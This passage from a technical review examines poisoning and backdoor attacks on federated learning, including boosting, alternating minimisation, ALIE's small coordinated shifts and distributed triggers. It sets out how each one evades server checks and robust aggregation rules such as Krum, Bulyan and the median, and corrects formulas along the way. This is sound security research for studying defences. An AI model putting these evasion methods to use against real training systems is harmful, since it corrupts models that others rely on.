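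### Boosting only the malicious part

The main experiments use ten clients, all of which take part in every round. If they share the 60,000 training images equally, each has 6,000. The server takes the full average of their models. The small three-layer network reaches 91.7% accuracy when trained centrally. Federated training stops at 91% accuracy or after 40 rounds.

In the simplest version of the attack, the malicious client trains its copy of the model for a few steps on the mislabelled sandal alone. It then multiplies its update by ten to offset the one-tenth weight the server will give it. Bhagoji and colleagues call this scaling explicit boosting, and the algebra is the same as in model replacement. After the third round, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence.

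They also tried an implicit version, which leaves the multiplication to the training procedure. The client measures its error on the model it expects after averaging, and the optimiser finds an update large enough to survive the averaging. The client's weight of one tenth in the average then shrinks every gradient by the same factor. The client needed about 2,000 steps per round, roughly four times as long as an honest client, and made the global model predict the wrong label in only four of ten rounds.

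Training on the sandal alone damages the client's model on everything else. The attacker can train on ordinary images as well, but must then decide which part of the update to multiply. A made-up model with two parameters illustrates the choice. The first parameter handles ordinary clothing. The second handles the chosen sandal, which the model classifies as a sneaker once that parameter reaches 0.50. Nine honest clients each move the first parameter by 0.20 and leave the second unchanged. The attacker's training moves them by 0.20 and 0.60.

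| What the malicious client sends | First parameter after averaging | Second parameter after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Its update as trained (0.20, 0.60) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| The whole update times ten (2.00, 6.00) | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Only the malicious part times ten (0.20, 6.00) | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the whole update adds the ordinary progress twice, once from the attacker and once from the nine honest clients, so the first parameter overshoots. Near convergence, there is hardly any ordinary progress left to double. This is why Bhagoji and colleagues say that model replacement does not work on a model that has not converged. In the version published at ICML 2019, they give their own goal as misclassification far from convergence.

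The overshoot also depends on the server. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, the global model moved only a tenth of the way towards the average each round, so the honest clients would have added 0.018, rather than 0.18, to the attacker's 0.20. A real network does not use separate parameters for the one sandal and for its ordinary classifications, so an attacker can only approximate the last row of the table.

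### Two checks by the server

Bhagoji and colleagues gave the server two checks that standard federated learning does not include. In the first, the server adds one client's update to the global model and measures the accuracy of the result on validation data. It flags the client if this accuracy is more than ten percentage points below that of the model it would get from all the other clients' updates.

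The second check uses the distances between updates. For each client, the server finds the smallest and largest distance from its update to any other client's, and it flags a client whose range differs too much from the range among the rest. They set no numerical limit for this check and judged the result from plots of the ranges. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from running either check.

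Explicit boosting fails the first check in every round, as the submitted model never came within ten points of the global model's accuracy. It also stands out in the second. To pass both, the attacker can train on a loss with three terms:

loss = λ · L_target + L_train + ρ · ‖δ − δ_prev‖

L_target measures the error on the chosen sandal with its false label, and it is the only term multiplied by the boosting factor λ, here 10. L_train is the ordinary error on the client's own correctly labelled images. The last term, weighted by ρ, grows with the distance between δ, the update the client is preparing, and δ_prev, the honest clients' average update from the previous round.

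With this loss the sandal still became a sneaker, and the malicious model passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. To do better, Bhagoji and colleagues split the loss in two and worked on the parts in turn, a method they call alternating minimisation. In each pass over its data, the client

1. takes a step that makes its model more likely to call the sandal a sneaker,
2. multiplies that step by λ and adds it to its model, and
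3. trains from there on the other two terms, ordinary accuracy and distance from the honest update.

The client repeats this until the model does well on both objectives. Optimizing them separately lets the client spend more effort on the harder one, and in the paper's experiments it took ten steps on accuracy and distance for each step on misclassifying the sandal. The submitted model's accuracy then stayed close to the global model's, and its distances overlapped with those among honest clients throughout.

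The drawback was a slower start than simple boosting, which reached a confidence of 0.93 in round 3. Bhagoji and colleagues write that the global model misclassified the sandal with high confidence from the second round, but their table gives a confidence of only 0.17 in round 2 and 0.34 in round 3, rising to 0.88 in round 4.

They also tested whether the attack would be exposed by interpretability tools, which produce pictures of the parts of an image that drove a model's decision. For a sample image, the pictures from a poisoned model and from a model trained only by honest clients were nearly indistinguishable.

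### What IID data let the attacker predict

To pass either check, the attacker has to guess at things it cannot see. It does not have the server's validation images, so it uses its own. Bhagoji and colleagues note that this works because the client's data and the validation data come from the same distribution. If a client had images from only two classes, its model could classify all of them correctly and still do badly on the server's validation images.

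The distance term relies on the previous round. The attacker knows its own update and the global model before and after that round. If a parameter went from 0.30 to 0.42 and the attacker's update accounted for 0.06 of the change, the honest clients must have contributed the other 0.06. The attacker assumes they will contribute about the same amount in the next round. If it has missed some rounds, it uses the average change per round since it last took part.

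Bhagoji and colleagues also tried to strengthen the attack with the same estimate. Model replacement ignores the honest updates on the assumption that they nearly cancel out close to convergence, so an estimate of them could help earlier in training. But subtracting the estimate from the attacker's finished update made the attack less successful and worsened the global model's convergence. One likely reason is that the subtraction also removes the honest clients' progress and multiplies any error in the estimate by the boosting factor.

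The attack worked when the client instead added its estimate of the honest clients' update to the global model before training, so that it started from where they would probably move the model. The table gives the global model's confidence that the sandal is a sneaker.

| Round | Boosting, no estimate | Boosting with estimate | Alternating, no estimate | Alternating with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
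| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

With the estimate, the stealthy attack succeeds about one round sooner, and by round 4 the estimate adds little to simple boosting. The conditions are also close to ideal for prediction, because the same nine honest clients take part each time, each with a large random sample, and the model is still moving steadily in one direction. If the server drew different clients with different data each round, a case Bhagoji and colleagues did not test, the last round would be a poorer guide to the next.

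*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) tested a backdoor attack with both IID and heterogeneous clients. The attacker uses its own clean images to simulate honest clients' training over several future rounds, then chooses the update whose backdoor best survives that simulation. The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, a pixel-pattern trigger and a server that limits the length of updates. The malicious client took part in 100 rounds chosen at random from the first 500 of 2,000.

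On IID clients, an attacker that looked ahead by simulating the other clients had an average attack success rate of 80.6% after the last malicious update, against 59.4% for one that did not. On a Dirichlet split with parameter 1, the figures were 73.8% and 47.6%. Both attackers did better with IID data, but simulation helped at least as much on the heterogeneous split. So a client's own data can be a useful guide to other clients even when the distributions differ, at least at that level of skew.

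### Krum, the median and 1,000 copies

Bhagoji and colleagues then replaced plain averaging with Krum, which keeps the single update closest to its neighbours. The attacker no longer had to overcome a weight of one tenth, so it used alternating minimisation with a boosting factor of only 2. Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, compared with about four expected from picking one of the ten clients at random. The global model classified the sandal as a sneaker and still converged to good accuracy.

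Bagdasaryan and colleagues had defeated Krum on text from very dissimilar users, so differences in the data could have explained its failure. Here Krum failed on IID data, which its theory assumes, although its guarantee also requires conditions on the loss that neural networks do not meet. IID data may even have helped the attacker. Whenever Krum picks the malicious update, the global model becomes one client's model, which is accurate only if that client's 6,000 images represent everyone's. Under simple boosting, which does not train on ordinary images, Krum picked the malicious update in 34 of 40 rounds, but the global model's accuracy was very low.

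When the server used the coordinate-wise median, an update trained only on the sandal, with no boosting, brought the global model's confidence in "sneaker" close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, and the model still converged well. One client among ten can shift the median of each parameter a little, and small shifts in many parameters may add up. Alternating minimisation did not work against the median. The successful attack was not designed to keep the malicious client's model accurate, so a server that combined the median with an accuracy check might have stopped both attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues did not test this combination.

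*BackFed* later retested both rules on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet split of parameter 0.5 and 10% malicious clients, selected at random along with the honest clients. The attackers poisoned their data with a fixed pixel pattern and did not know which rule the server used. Over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the average success rate was 58.2% with plain averaging, 59.5% with the median and 5.1% with Krum. Krum failed in a different test, where all the malicious clients attacked in one round with scaled updates and the success rate was 75.8%. The 5.1% result does not contradict the result of 26 rounds in 40, since the attackers in the *BackFed* test did not try to resemble honest clients, but it does suggest that an attacker has to prepare for Krum to defeat it.

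As a baseline, Bhagoji and colleagues also gave the malicious client up to 1,000 copies of the sandal labelled as a sneaker and let it train normally. The global model never classified the sandal as a sneaker, whether the copies were identical or had slight random noise added. In centrally trained networks, about 50 poisoned examples had been enough. Multiplying the data-poisoned update by the boosting factor also failed, because it boosted the ordinary part of the update too and harmed the global model.

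They conclude that model poisoning is much more effective than data poisoning in federated learning. The evidence is strong for this task, but the task is especially hard for data poisoning because the nine honest clients hold most of the training set's sandals, all correctly labelled. In the *BackFed* test, the same share of malicious clients got a pixel pattern into the model more than half the time by data poisoning alone, probably because no honest client had any images with the pattern.

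### More targets, other data and 100 clients

When the attacker wanted ten images misclassified instead of one, simple boosting still worked but lowered the global model's accuracy. Alternating minimisation avoided this drop. Results were similar on the Adult Census dataset, where the model uses personal details to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Simple boosting cut accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%, while alternating minimisation kept it at 84% and the model gave the wrong answer with a confidence of about 0.7.

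The appendix adds runs with 100 clients, of which the server picks ten at random per round. This setup is closer to real federated learning than the main experiments, and harder for the attacker. The malicious client takes part in only about five of the 50 rounds allowed. It also has only about 600 images, which makes it harder to keep its model accurate while training on the sandal. Alternating minimisation raised the malicious model's accuracy, but the shortage of data limited the gain. Bhagoji and colleagues left open whether artificially varied copies of the images would help.

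The attack met its goal by the end of training, but the wrong label was missing in some of the rounds when only honest clients took part.

| Question | Ten clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| How many clients? | 1 of 10 | 1 of 100 |
| Sure to be selected? | Yes, in every round | No, about one round in ten |
| Knowledge of the server | Its own weight in the average, the aggregation rule and the two checks | The same |
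| Knowledge of other clients | Not their current updates, but their combined update in the previous round | Only their average step since the attacker was last selected |
| Data | About 6,000 IID images and the chosen example | About 600 IID images and the chosen example |
| Timing | From the start of training, in every round | Whenever the server selects it |

Bhagoji and colleagues describe their attacker as highly constrained. Its knowledge of the other clients is limited, but in the main experiments it is one of ten clients and participates in every round.

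### Does the wrong label outlast the attacker?

In the August 2019 version of their paper, Bagdasaryan and colleagues made this their main objection. They describe Bhagoji and colleagues' attack as a modification of their own method that raises the learning rate on the backdoor examples. They say the high rate causes catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something else, so the attacker has to take part in every round to keep the backdoor working. They add that the attack changes the label of just one image and does not converge on large networks. Bhagoji and colleagues call the two papers concurrent and independent.

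Neither group reports running the other's attack. The ten-client experiments cannot resolve the disagreement because the attacker never leaves, so they don't show what happens after its last update. The 100-client runs are the best evidence in the paper, and they partly support Bagdasaryan and colleagues, since the label disappeared in some rounds without the attacker. The criticism about large networks also holds insofar as Bhagoji and colleagues tested only small ones.

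Boosting alone does not explain why one backdoor would fade faster. Model replacement also multiplies its update, and after averaging, both methods leave the global model close to the one the attacker trained. Bagdasaryan and colleagues train the malicious model slowly so that it stays near the global model, which may help the backdoor persist. But the two sets of experiments differ in at least three other ways that would also affect how long a backdoor lasts.

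The stage of training and the honest clients' data may both affect how long a backdoor lasts. Bhagoji and colleagues attack from the start, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the model quickly forgot backdoors from the very early rounds. In their image tests, only the attacker had pictures with the backdoor feature, yet the backdoor for green cars did not last as well as the one for cars in front of a striped wall. They suggest that green cars are closer to what honest clients have. An ordinary sandal is closer still, and with IID data every honest client has hundreds of sandal images, or dozens in the larger federation.

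The server's step size also matters. Bhagoji and colleagues' server takes a much larger step each round than the server in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments. *BackFed* compared server learning rates and found that a higher rate makes the model pick up a backdoor faster and forget it faster once the attack stops. Step size does not fully explain how long backdoors last, because the text experiments used nearly the full average and some late backdoors still lasted a long time.

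Later researchers measured backdoors after the attacker had left. *Neurotoxin* (2022), an attack designed for durability, assumes that a compromised device can take part only a limited number of times, and tests the backdoor while only honest clients update the model. Wen and colleagues' results bear most directly on the dispute. They regard their simpler attacker, which does not look ahead, as covering Bhagoji and colleagues' method when the server limits update length. On IID clients, its backdoor averaged 59.4% success after the last malicious update, so an attacker of this kind does not need to take part in every round. However, it took part in 100 of 500 rounds, about twice as many as expected for a single client in 100, and nothing in the honest clients' data counteracted its pixel pattern.

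Whether a backdoor counts as lasting also depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), an attack on federated surveillance systems, the success rate fell quickly to 40% but then lingered at lower levels for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent configuration, it had not settled below 20% after 919 rounds without an attack.

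## 2019: small coordinated changes hidden in the normal spread of updates

In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the malicious clients all send the same small change to many parameters. The change goes unnoticed because honest clients' updates differ from one another by at least as much. In model replacement and boosting, by contrast, the attacker sends an update that is far too large and tries to disguise it.

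The attack was designed for distributed training, where one organisation splits a dataset among its own machines to train faster. Every machine takes part in every round, and the data are IID because the owner distributes them at random. Baruch and colleagues chose this setting because defences such as Krum assume IID data. They argued that Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack was easier to carry out, since federated clients with unlike data break that assumption even without an attack. Researchers have since tested Baruch and colleagues' attack widely in federated learning, usually under the name ALIE or LIE.

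### How far can the attackers move?

With IID data, the values that clients send for any single parameter scatter around a common mean μ with standard deviation σ. Baruch and colleagues assume that this scatter follows a normal distribution. An attacker with several clients can train each of them honestly and use the mean and spread of their results to estimate μ and σ, without seeing any honest client's data or update. Earlier work on these defences had assumed an attacker who knows everything.

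The attacker then has to decide how far from μ its clients can go. Against a rule built on the median, it wants the value its clients send to become the median. With n clients, m of them malicious, a majority is ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ (the brackets mean rounding down). The attacker therefore needs

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

honest clients to lie further out than its own. If they do, the middle of the sorted list falls inside the block of identical malicious values.

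The paper's example has 50 clients, 24 of them malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients whose values lie farther from the mean than its own. In the first version of the paper, the calculation uses all 50 clients, giving (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96. In a normal distribution, 96% of values lie below the mean plus 1.75σ, so the attacker can shift its value by 1.75σ.

The denominator is wrong. The 24 malicious clients all send the same value, so none of them can lie beyond it, and both outliers must come from the 26 honest clients. The fraction should be (26 − 2)/26 = 0.923, which gives a shift of about 1.43σ. The version of *A Little Is Enough* sent to the NeurIPS conference later in 2019 appears to count only honest clients, because a reviewer who asked for a clearer formula wrote the fraction as (n − m − s)/(n − m). *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura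 and colleagues, 2022) and *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, give equivalent formulas.

At 1.75σ, only one of the 26 honest clients would lie further out on average, and the attacker needs two. At 1.43σ, the average is two, but the number varies between parameters. If the values are normal and the estimates exact, at least two honest clients lie further out for about three parameters in five. For the rest, the median still lands among the highest honest values because 24 of the 50 values are piled up on one side, but too few honest values lie further out to hide the attacker's.

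The range of allowed shifts shrinks quickly as the attacker's share of clients falls. In a large federation, the corrected formula allows a shift of 0.97σ with 40% malicious clients, 0.43σ with 25%, 0.14σ with 10% and 0.01σ with 1%. If the server selects ten clients and two are malicious, it allows no shift. *FedSECA* (2024), a defence paper that tested the attack in a federation of a few organisations, reports that the formula was ineffective there and sets the shift by hand at slightly more than 1σ. Many later tests of the attack therefore use a shift that the original argument does not justify.

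### Why the robust rules let it through

The trimmed mean in these experiments keeps the n − 2m values nearest to the median of each parameter and averages them, whereas the version Yin and colleagues analysed drops a fixed number of values from each end. Once the malicious value is the median, the rule keeps every malicious client's value and fills the remaining places with the nearest honest values on either side. Most of the honest values it discards are on the far side of μ and would have pulled the average back.

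Krum fails much as it did on Bagdasaryan and colleagues' text data, where it chose an update close to the centre. In a model with d parameters, an honest update lies about σ√d from the mean of the honest updates. A malicious update that shifts each parameter by 0.2σ would lie only 0.2σ√d away if the attacker knew that mean exactly. Estimating it from 12 clients adds an error of about 0.29σ per parameter, which brings the total distance to roughly 0.35σ√d. The malicious update is still much nearer the centre than a typical honest one, and it has identical copies at distance zero, so Krum will tend to choose it.

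Bulyan, a rule from 2018, already addressed a different weakness in Krum. Because Krum compares updates only by total distance, an attacker can leave nearly every parameter alone and put the whole distance into one. In a model with a million parameters, two honest updates lie more than 1,000σ apart in total, so that one parameter could change by a very large amount. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the selected client each time, until it has chosen n − 2m clients. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4m values nearest to the median of the chosen group, which excludes a single extreme value. However, Bulyan needs at least 4m + 3 clients, so it tolerates just under a quarter of them being malicious.

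Small shifts across all parameters get past both of Bulyan's steps, selecting clients and then averaging their values. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, Bulyan selects 27. If Krum ranks the malicious clients first, all 12 are selected, and their share rises from 24% to 44%. Bulyan then averages only three values per parameter, and all three can be malicious.

### Drift that wrecks a model

Baruch and colleagues first used the range to lower the model's overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with 20% malicious clients shifting every parameter by 1σ, accuracy fell by 66% of its normal value under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean, compared with 28% under plain averaging. With 5% malicious clients, accuracy under Krum still fell by a third.

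These runs used larger shifts than the argument allows. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, 12 malicious clients out of 51 shifted each parameter by 1.5σ, chosen to stay safely under the 1.75σ from the example with 24 malicious clients out of 50. With 12 out of 51, the attacker needs 14 of the 39 honest clients to be further out than its own updates, and the corrected formula gives a limit of 0.36σ. The damage was real, but the shift that caused it exceeded this limit.

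These small changes do harm because they push the model in almost the same direction every round, and the random noise in honest updates does not cancel that steady drift. On IID CIFAR-10, Özfatura and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the pushes in successive rounds, where 1 means identical directions. It rose to 0.999 when clients used heavy momentum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the push every other round, with the trimmed mean at the server, training converged normally.

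### Fitting a backdoor inside the range

In the backdoor version, the attackers look for a model within the permitted range that also gives their chosen answer on backdoor inputs. They start from the estimated mean of the honest models and train on backdoor examples, with a penalty for moving away from that mean, as in constrain-and-scale. The penalty measures each parameter's movement relative to its own σ, so parameters that vary more across honest clients can move further. The attackers then clip any parameter outside the range, and all of them send the resulting model.

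The tests in *A Little Is Enough* used 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, and a limit of 0.2σ, which is inside the range under either formula. The MNIST network had about 80,000 parameters and the CIFAR-10 network about a million. The trigger was a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner. The attackers trained on 1,000 images with this trigger in each round so that the model would assign class 0 to any image that had it. The table gives main-task accuracy and attack success rate in percent.

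| Server rule | MNIST, main task | MNIST, attack success | CIFAR-10, main task | CIFAR-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 96.1 | – | 59.6 | – |
| Plain averaging | 96.0 | 36.9 | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 100.0 | 52.5 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 99.9 | 51.9 | 84.3 |

On CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy fell by 4 to 7.7 percentage points under the three robust rules. Baruch and colleagues say this would probably not raise suspicion when a server is training for a new task and has no expected accuracy to compare against. The baseline had neither an attack nor a defence, so the rules themselves may account for part of the loss. The CIFAR-10 model was also weak, so its drop from 59.6% to 51.9% is weak evidence about whether the attack would be as hard to notice in a good model. In the published abstract, Baruch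 and colleagues report that backdoors did hurt accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

They also tried a backdoor for one particular training image, much as Bhagoji and colleagues did with an image of a sandal. The model gave the image the wrong label more than 95% of the time. Overall accuracy fell by less than one point on MNIST and by up to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10.

### Plain averaging resisted best

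A success rate of 7.3% is below the roughly 10% expected of a clean model. Only the rule with no protection stopped the backdoor.

Plain averaging resists the attack better than the defenses do because it dilutes the malicious shift. Suppose all 12 attackers shift a parameter by 0.2σ. Plain averaging multiplies that by 12/51, so the global model moves by about 0.05σ. Krum passes on the full 0.2σ if it picks a malicious client, and Bulyan can do the same. The trimmed mean around the median passes on about 0.19σ, because the honest values it keeps are the ones that surround the malicious value. Yin and colleagues' version would have passed on about 0.09σ, because it trims honest values evenly from both ends. Baruch and colleagues did not run that version on the grounds that the analysis and results are similar for all the variants, but by this arithmetic they are not that similar at small shifts.

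This protection lasts only while the attackers keep their shift small. In another MNIST run, Baruch and colleagues raised the limit to 1σ and gave the backdoor more weight in the loss. Under plain averaging, the attack then succeeded 100% of the time with 95.6% main-task accuracy, while models trained with the other rules were less accurate on ordinary images than before. The arithmetic again fits the result, since a 1σ shift by 12 of 51 workers moves the average by 0.24σ, close to the shift the robust rules had let through in the first test.

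Baruch and colleagues reject plain averaging mainly because much cruder attacks, such as a single scaled update, defeat it. An attacker unsure of the server's rule could have one client send a scaled update and use the rest for the small coordinated shift. The objection is sound for plain averaging but weaker if the server also limits the length of each update, which would restrain the scaled client while averaging still diluted the attacker's other eleven. Baruch and colleagues did not test that combination.

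The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about how much the result proves. One asked whether it was a tautology that defences fail outside their assumptions, since the proofs for Krum require the noise in honest updates to be small compared with the true gradient, and this attack depends on large noise. The summary review (NeurIPS, 2019) made a similar point, saying that some of the defeated methods may still be robust in their original setting. That is fair to the theorems, but Baruch and colleagues found enough noise to hide the attack on MNIST with IID clients, which is close to the most favourable case for the defences, so the theorems' conditions seldom hold in practice.

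Another reviewer objected to the claim of beating "all existing defenses" because it left out DRACO, in which several machines compute the same gradients so that the server can compare the copies. DRACO requires the server to distribute the data, which a federated learning server cannot do.

### What unlike data do to the attack

When clients hold different data, their updates spread more widely, so attackers can shift theirs further without standing out more. In the invented example used earlier for model replacement, the individual part of an update had a typical size of 0.02 for IID clients and 0.30 for clients with different data. A shift of 0.2σ is therefore 0.004 in the first case and 0.06, fifteen times as large, in the second.

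The attacker's estimates may also get worse. If the attacker has captured 12 clients at random, the error in its estimate of μ is still about 0.29σ, which is larger in absolute terms but not relative to the spread. The estimates become less reliable when the captured clients resemble one another, for example because they all run the same infected app in one country. Their mean is then biased towards their own kind of data, and the attacker underestimates how much the rest of the federation varies.

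The assumption that honest updates follow a bell curve can also fail. For example, a parameter might matter only for recognising trucks. Of 39 honest clients, four have pictures of trucks and send about 1, and the other 35 send about 0 with a spread of 0.02. The true mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation about 0.30. If the attackers use these figures, the formula for 12 attackers out of 51 clients allows a value of 0.21. They need 14 honest clients beyond that value, but there are only four, so the median stays near 0. If the attackers instead use their own data and none of them has any trucks, they estimate a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.02, and move by less than 0.01. In both cases the attack achieves almost nothing on this parameter, though it may do very well on others where the clients' differences are spread more evenly.

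### Later tests with IID and heterogeneous clients

Most of the later evidence suggests that the attack is stronger when non-IID data widens the spread of honest updates. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and gave the honest clients different digits by sorting the images by label. They describe this attack and a related one as "much stronger in the non-iid setup". This is partly because the defences themselves perform worse on non-IID data. In a separate run with no attackers and unequal class sizes, the coordinate-wise median reached 97.7% accuracy with IID clients and 80.4% with non-IID ones, while plain averaging stayed near 98.8% in both.

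*Fabricated Flips* (2022), an attack paper, varied how much clients' data differed on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that the 2019 attack's success fell drastically as clients became more alike. It attributes this to the attack's small, fixed shift, which was designed for IID data and gets past a defence more easily when honest updates are already diverse. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) compared five attacks on CIFAR-100 under two strongly skewed splits, with 10% to 40% malicious clients. The 2019 attack was the hardest for every defence, and several defences ended up close to random guessing.

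Two results suggest the opposite or make the pattern less clear. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) built a hybrid attack on a similar principle and found it weaker on non-IID clients, because the variance estimates became extremely large at the parameters it targeted. Limiting these estimates improved the attack again. Zhang and colleagues tested the 2019 attack on IID clients and on a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5. They rank it among the three most damaging attacks on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, so the dataset may matter as well as the split.

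Several of these comparisons give the attacker more information than its own clients hold. Karimireddy and colleagues gave the malicious clients the entire dataset, *FedSECA* computes the mean and spread from the honest updates themselves, and Özfatura and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the data. Such tests measure the benefit of a wider spread but leave out the estimation errors that an attacker limited to its own clients would make. They also measure lost accuracy, and none of the later tests described here ran the backdoor version on clients whose data differ. Fitting a specific backdoor behaviour into the range is harder than pushing every parameter the same way.

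The natural defence is to reduce the spread of updates. Karimireddy and colleagues had each client send a running average of its gradients (momentum). They also added bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates and averages them in small groups before applying a robust rule. The group averages differ less than the individual updates, and most of the rules improved under nearly every attack. However, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that, in the worst case, bucketing multiplies the malicious share by the group size. With pairs, 12 malicious clients among 51 could contaminate 12 of 26 groups.

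### The six questions

| Question | Backdoor tests in *A Little Is Enough* |
|---|---|
| How many clients? | 12 of 51, working together |
| Sure to be selected? | Yes, every client takes part in every round |
| Knowledge of the server | The number of clients; the attackers send the same values whichever robust rule it uses |
| Knowledge of other clients | None directly; the attackers estimate the mean and spread from their own IID data |
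| Data | An IID share of the training set, and the only images with the pixel pattern |
| Timing | Throughout training |

The first two answers are the most demanding. In the deployment of ten million phones that Sun and colleagues had in mind, 24% would be 2.4 million phones. Random selection also makes the permitted shift less predictable for the attacker, because it changes with the number of attacker clients selected each round. The attackers never leave in these tests, so the results don't measure whether the backdoor persists without them.

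## 2020: splitting the trigger among several clients

The malicious clients in *A Little Is Enough* work together by sending identical updates. The distributed backdoor attack in *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) instead cuts the trigger into pieces, and each malicious client trains on only one. The attacker then uses the whole trigger on the finished model, although no client ever trained on it. The attack depends on collusion, which Nguyen and colleagues define as one adversary controlling several clients and needing their poisoned updates to plant the backdoor.

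Xie and colleagues (not the group that wrote the 2023 survey) reported that splitting the trigger among several clients made a backdoor stronger, more persistent and harder to detect than having a single client use the whole trigger. Many later attacks build on the idea, and DBA has become a standard test for defences. In November 2026, *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* by Lian, Zeng and Wang showed that most of the reported advantage came from giving the attacker four clients instead of one.

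### Four pieces of one pattern

For handwritten digits, the trigger is four short white bars in the top left corner of the image. Each of four malicious clients adds a different bar to some of its training images, relabels those images as "2" and mixes them with correctly labelled ones. The same scheme makes a CIFAR-10 model classify images with the trigger as "bird" and a model for Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) classify them as "bullfrog".

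The fourth dataset has about 1.8 million loan records, and the model predicts the status of each loan. Three clients each change two columns that a clean model hardly uses, setting the values slightly above their normal maximum. The attacker wants the model to predict a rare status, used for loans that the borrower repaid but that did not meet the lender's credit policy.

None of the four datasets was split IID across clients. Xie and colleagues divided each image dataset among 100 clients using a Dirichlet distribution, with a parameter of 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for Tiny-ImageNet. They divided the loan data by US state, which gave 51 clients.

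For a fair comparison, the experiments matched the total number of trigger pixels. Each piece has a quarter of the pixels, so four malicious clients with one piece each change about as many pixels as one malicious client with the whole trigger. The experiments also excluded test images that already belonged to the attacker's class, so a clean model would score close to 0% rather than 10%.

### Forced selection and scaled updates

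Xie and colleagues ran the attack in two ways. In the repeated version, every malicious client takes part in every round, and randomly chosen honest clients bring the total to ten. They forced this selection to see differences quickly and to keep chance in the selection of malicious clients from affecting the results.

This assumption is generous to the attacker. If the server picked ten of 100 clients at random, all four malicious clients would be in the same round about once in 18,700 rounds, and about 65% of rounds would include none of them. Forced selection puts four malicious updates into each round, ten times the number expected under random selection. The single attacker in the comparison also takes part in every round, but it sends only one of the ten updates.

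In the scaled version, each malicious client attacks once and multiplies its update as in model replacement, by a factor of 100 for images. On the digits, the four clients attack in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker attacks in round 18. Each later client starts from a global model that already responds to the earlier pieces of the trigger, and has to add its own piece without erasing them.

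The attack did badly when all four clients sent scaled updates in the same round, because the server added four full replacement steps at once. This overshot and ruined the model's main-task accuracy. Large scaling factors did damage even when the clients sent their updates one at a time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a factor of 110 cut main-task accuracy to 2.75% in the round of the last injection. Accuracy generally recovers within some rounds of honest training, but a server that tests its model every round would detect the drop.

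DBA beat the single attacker on all four datasets in the repeated version. In the scaled version, both attacks reached high success rates, but DBA's faded more slowly. On the digit dataset, its success rate was still 89% after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the single attacker.

An appendix to the paper compares DBA more closely with a single attacker that also injects its backdoor several times, with proportionally fewer poisoned images each time. DBA did better on the digits and loans, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Xie and colleagues objected that this setting was not entirely fair to DBA, because the single attacker attacks several times while each DBA client attacks once. When they split the single attacker's dataset into parts and used one part per injection, DBA was again more persistent. The mixed result already suggested that the number of injections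 mattered a great deal.

The DBA experiments also varied how much the clients' data differed, with Dirichlet parameters from 0.08 to 10, where 10 gives every client a fairly even mix of classes. In the repeated attack against plain averaging, the success rate hardly changed. DBA therefore doesn't need heterogeneous data when the server only averages, although an attacker who supplies four of every ten updates might be expected to succeed on any split.

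### FoolsGold and the geometric median

The evidence for stealth comes mainly from tests against two defences. One is FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) designed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*. It defends against sybils, which are multiple clients that one attacker runs under different identities. They demonstrated the threat with ten honest clients, each holding all the images of one digit. One sybil that labelled 1s as 7s made the model misread 35.9% of the 1s. Two sybils raised that to 96.2%, because they outnumbered the only honest client with any 1s.

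FoolsGold works on the directions of the clients' updates.

1. The server keeps a running sum of all the updates that each client has sent.
2. It measures the angle between each pair of sums, concentrating on the parameters that matter most to the model's answers.
3. It gives less weight to clients whose sums point in similar directions.

Fung and colleagues compare the directions of updates because an attacker can freely change the length of its update, but changing the direction weakens the attack. They add up updates over many rounds because training on small random batches makes any single update noisy. Unlike Krum and the trimmed mean, the defence does not require the server to know the number of attackers. The server must see individual updates, however, so secure aggregation would disable the defence. Every class also needs at least one honest client with examples of it. The defence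 was not designed to catch scaled updates, since other defences detect those by their size. The ten clients with one digit each suited the method well because it relies on honest clients having different data.

*The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, the later conference version of Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh's FoolsGold paper, distinguishes clones, which all train on the same data, from act-alikes, which train on different data. It presents FoolsGold as a defence against clones. DBA's clients are closer to act-alikes, because each has its own images and its own piece of the trigger, although they share a target label. Splitting the trigger could therefore, in principle, help the attacker get past FoolsGold.

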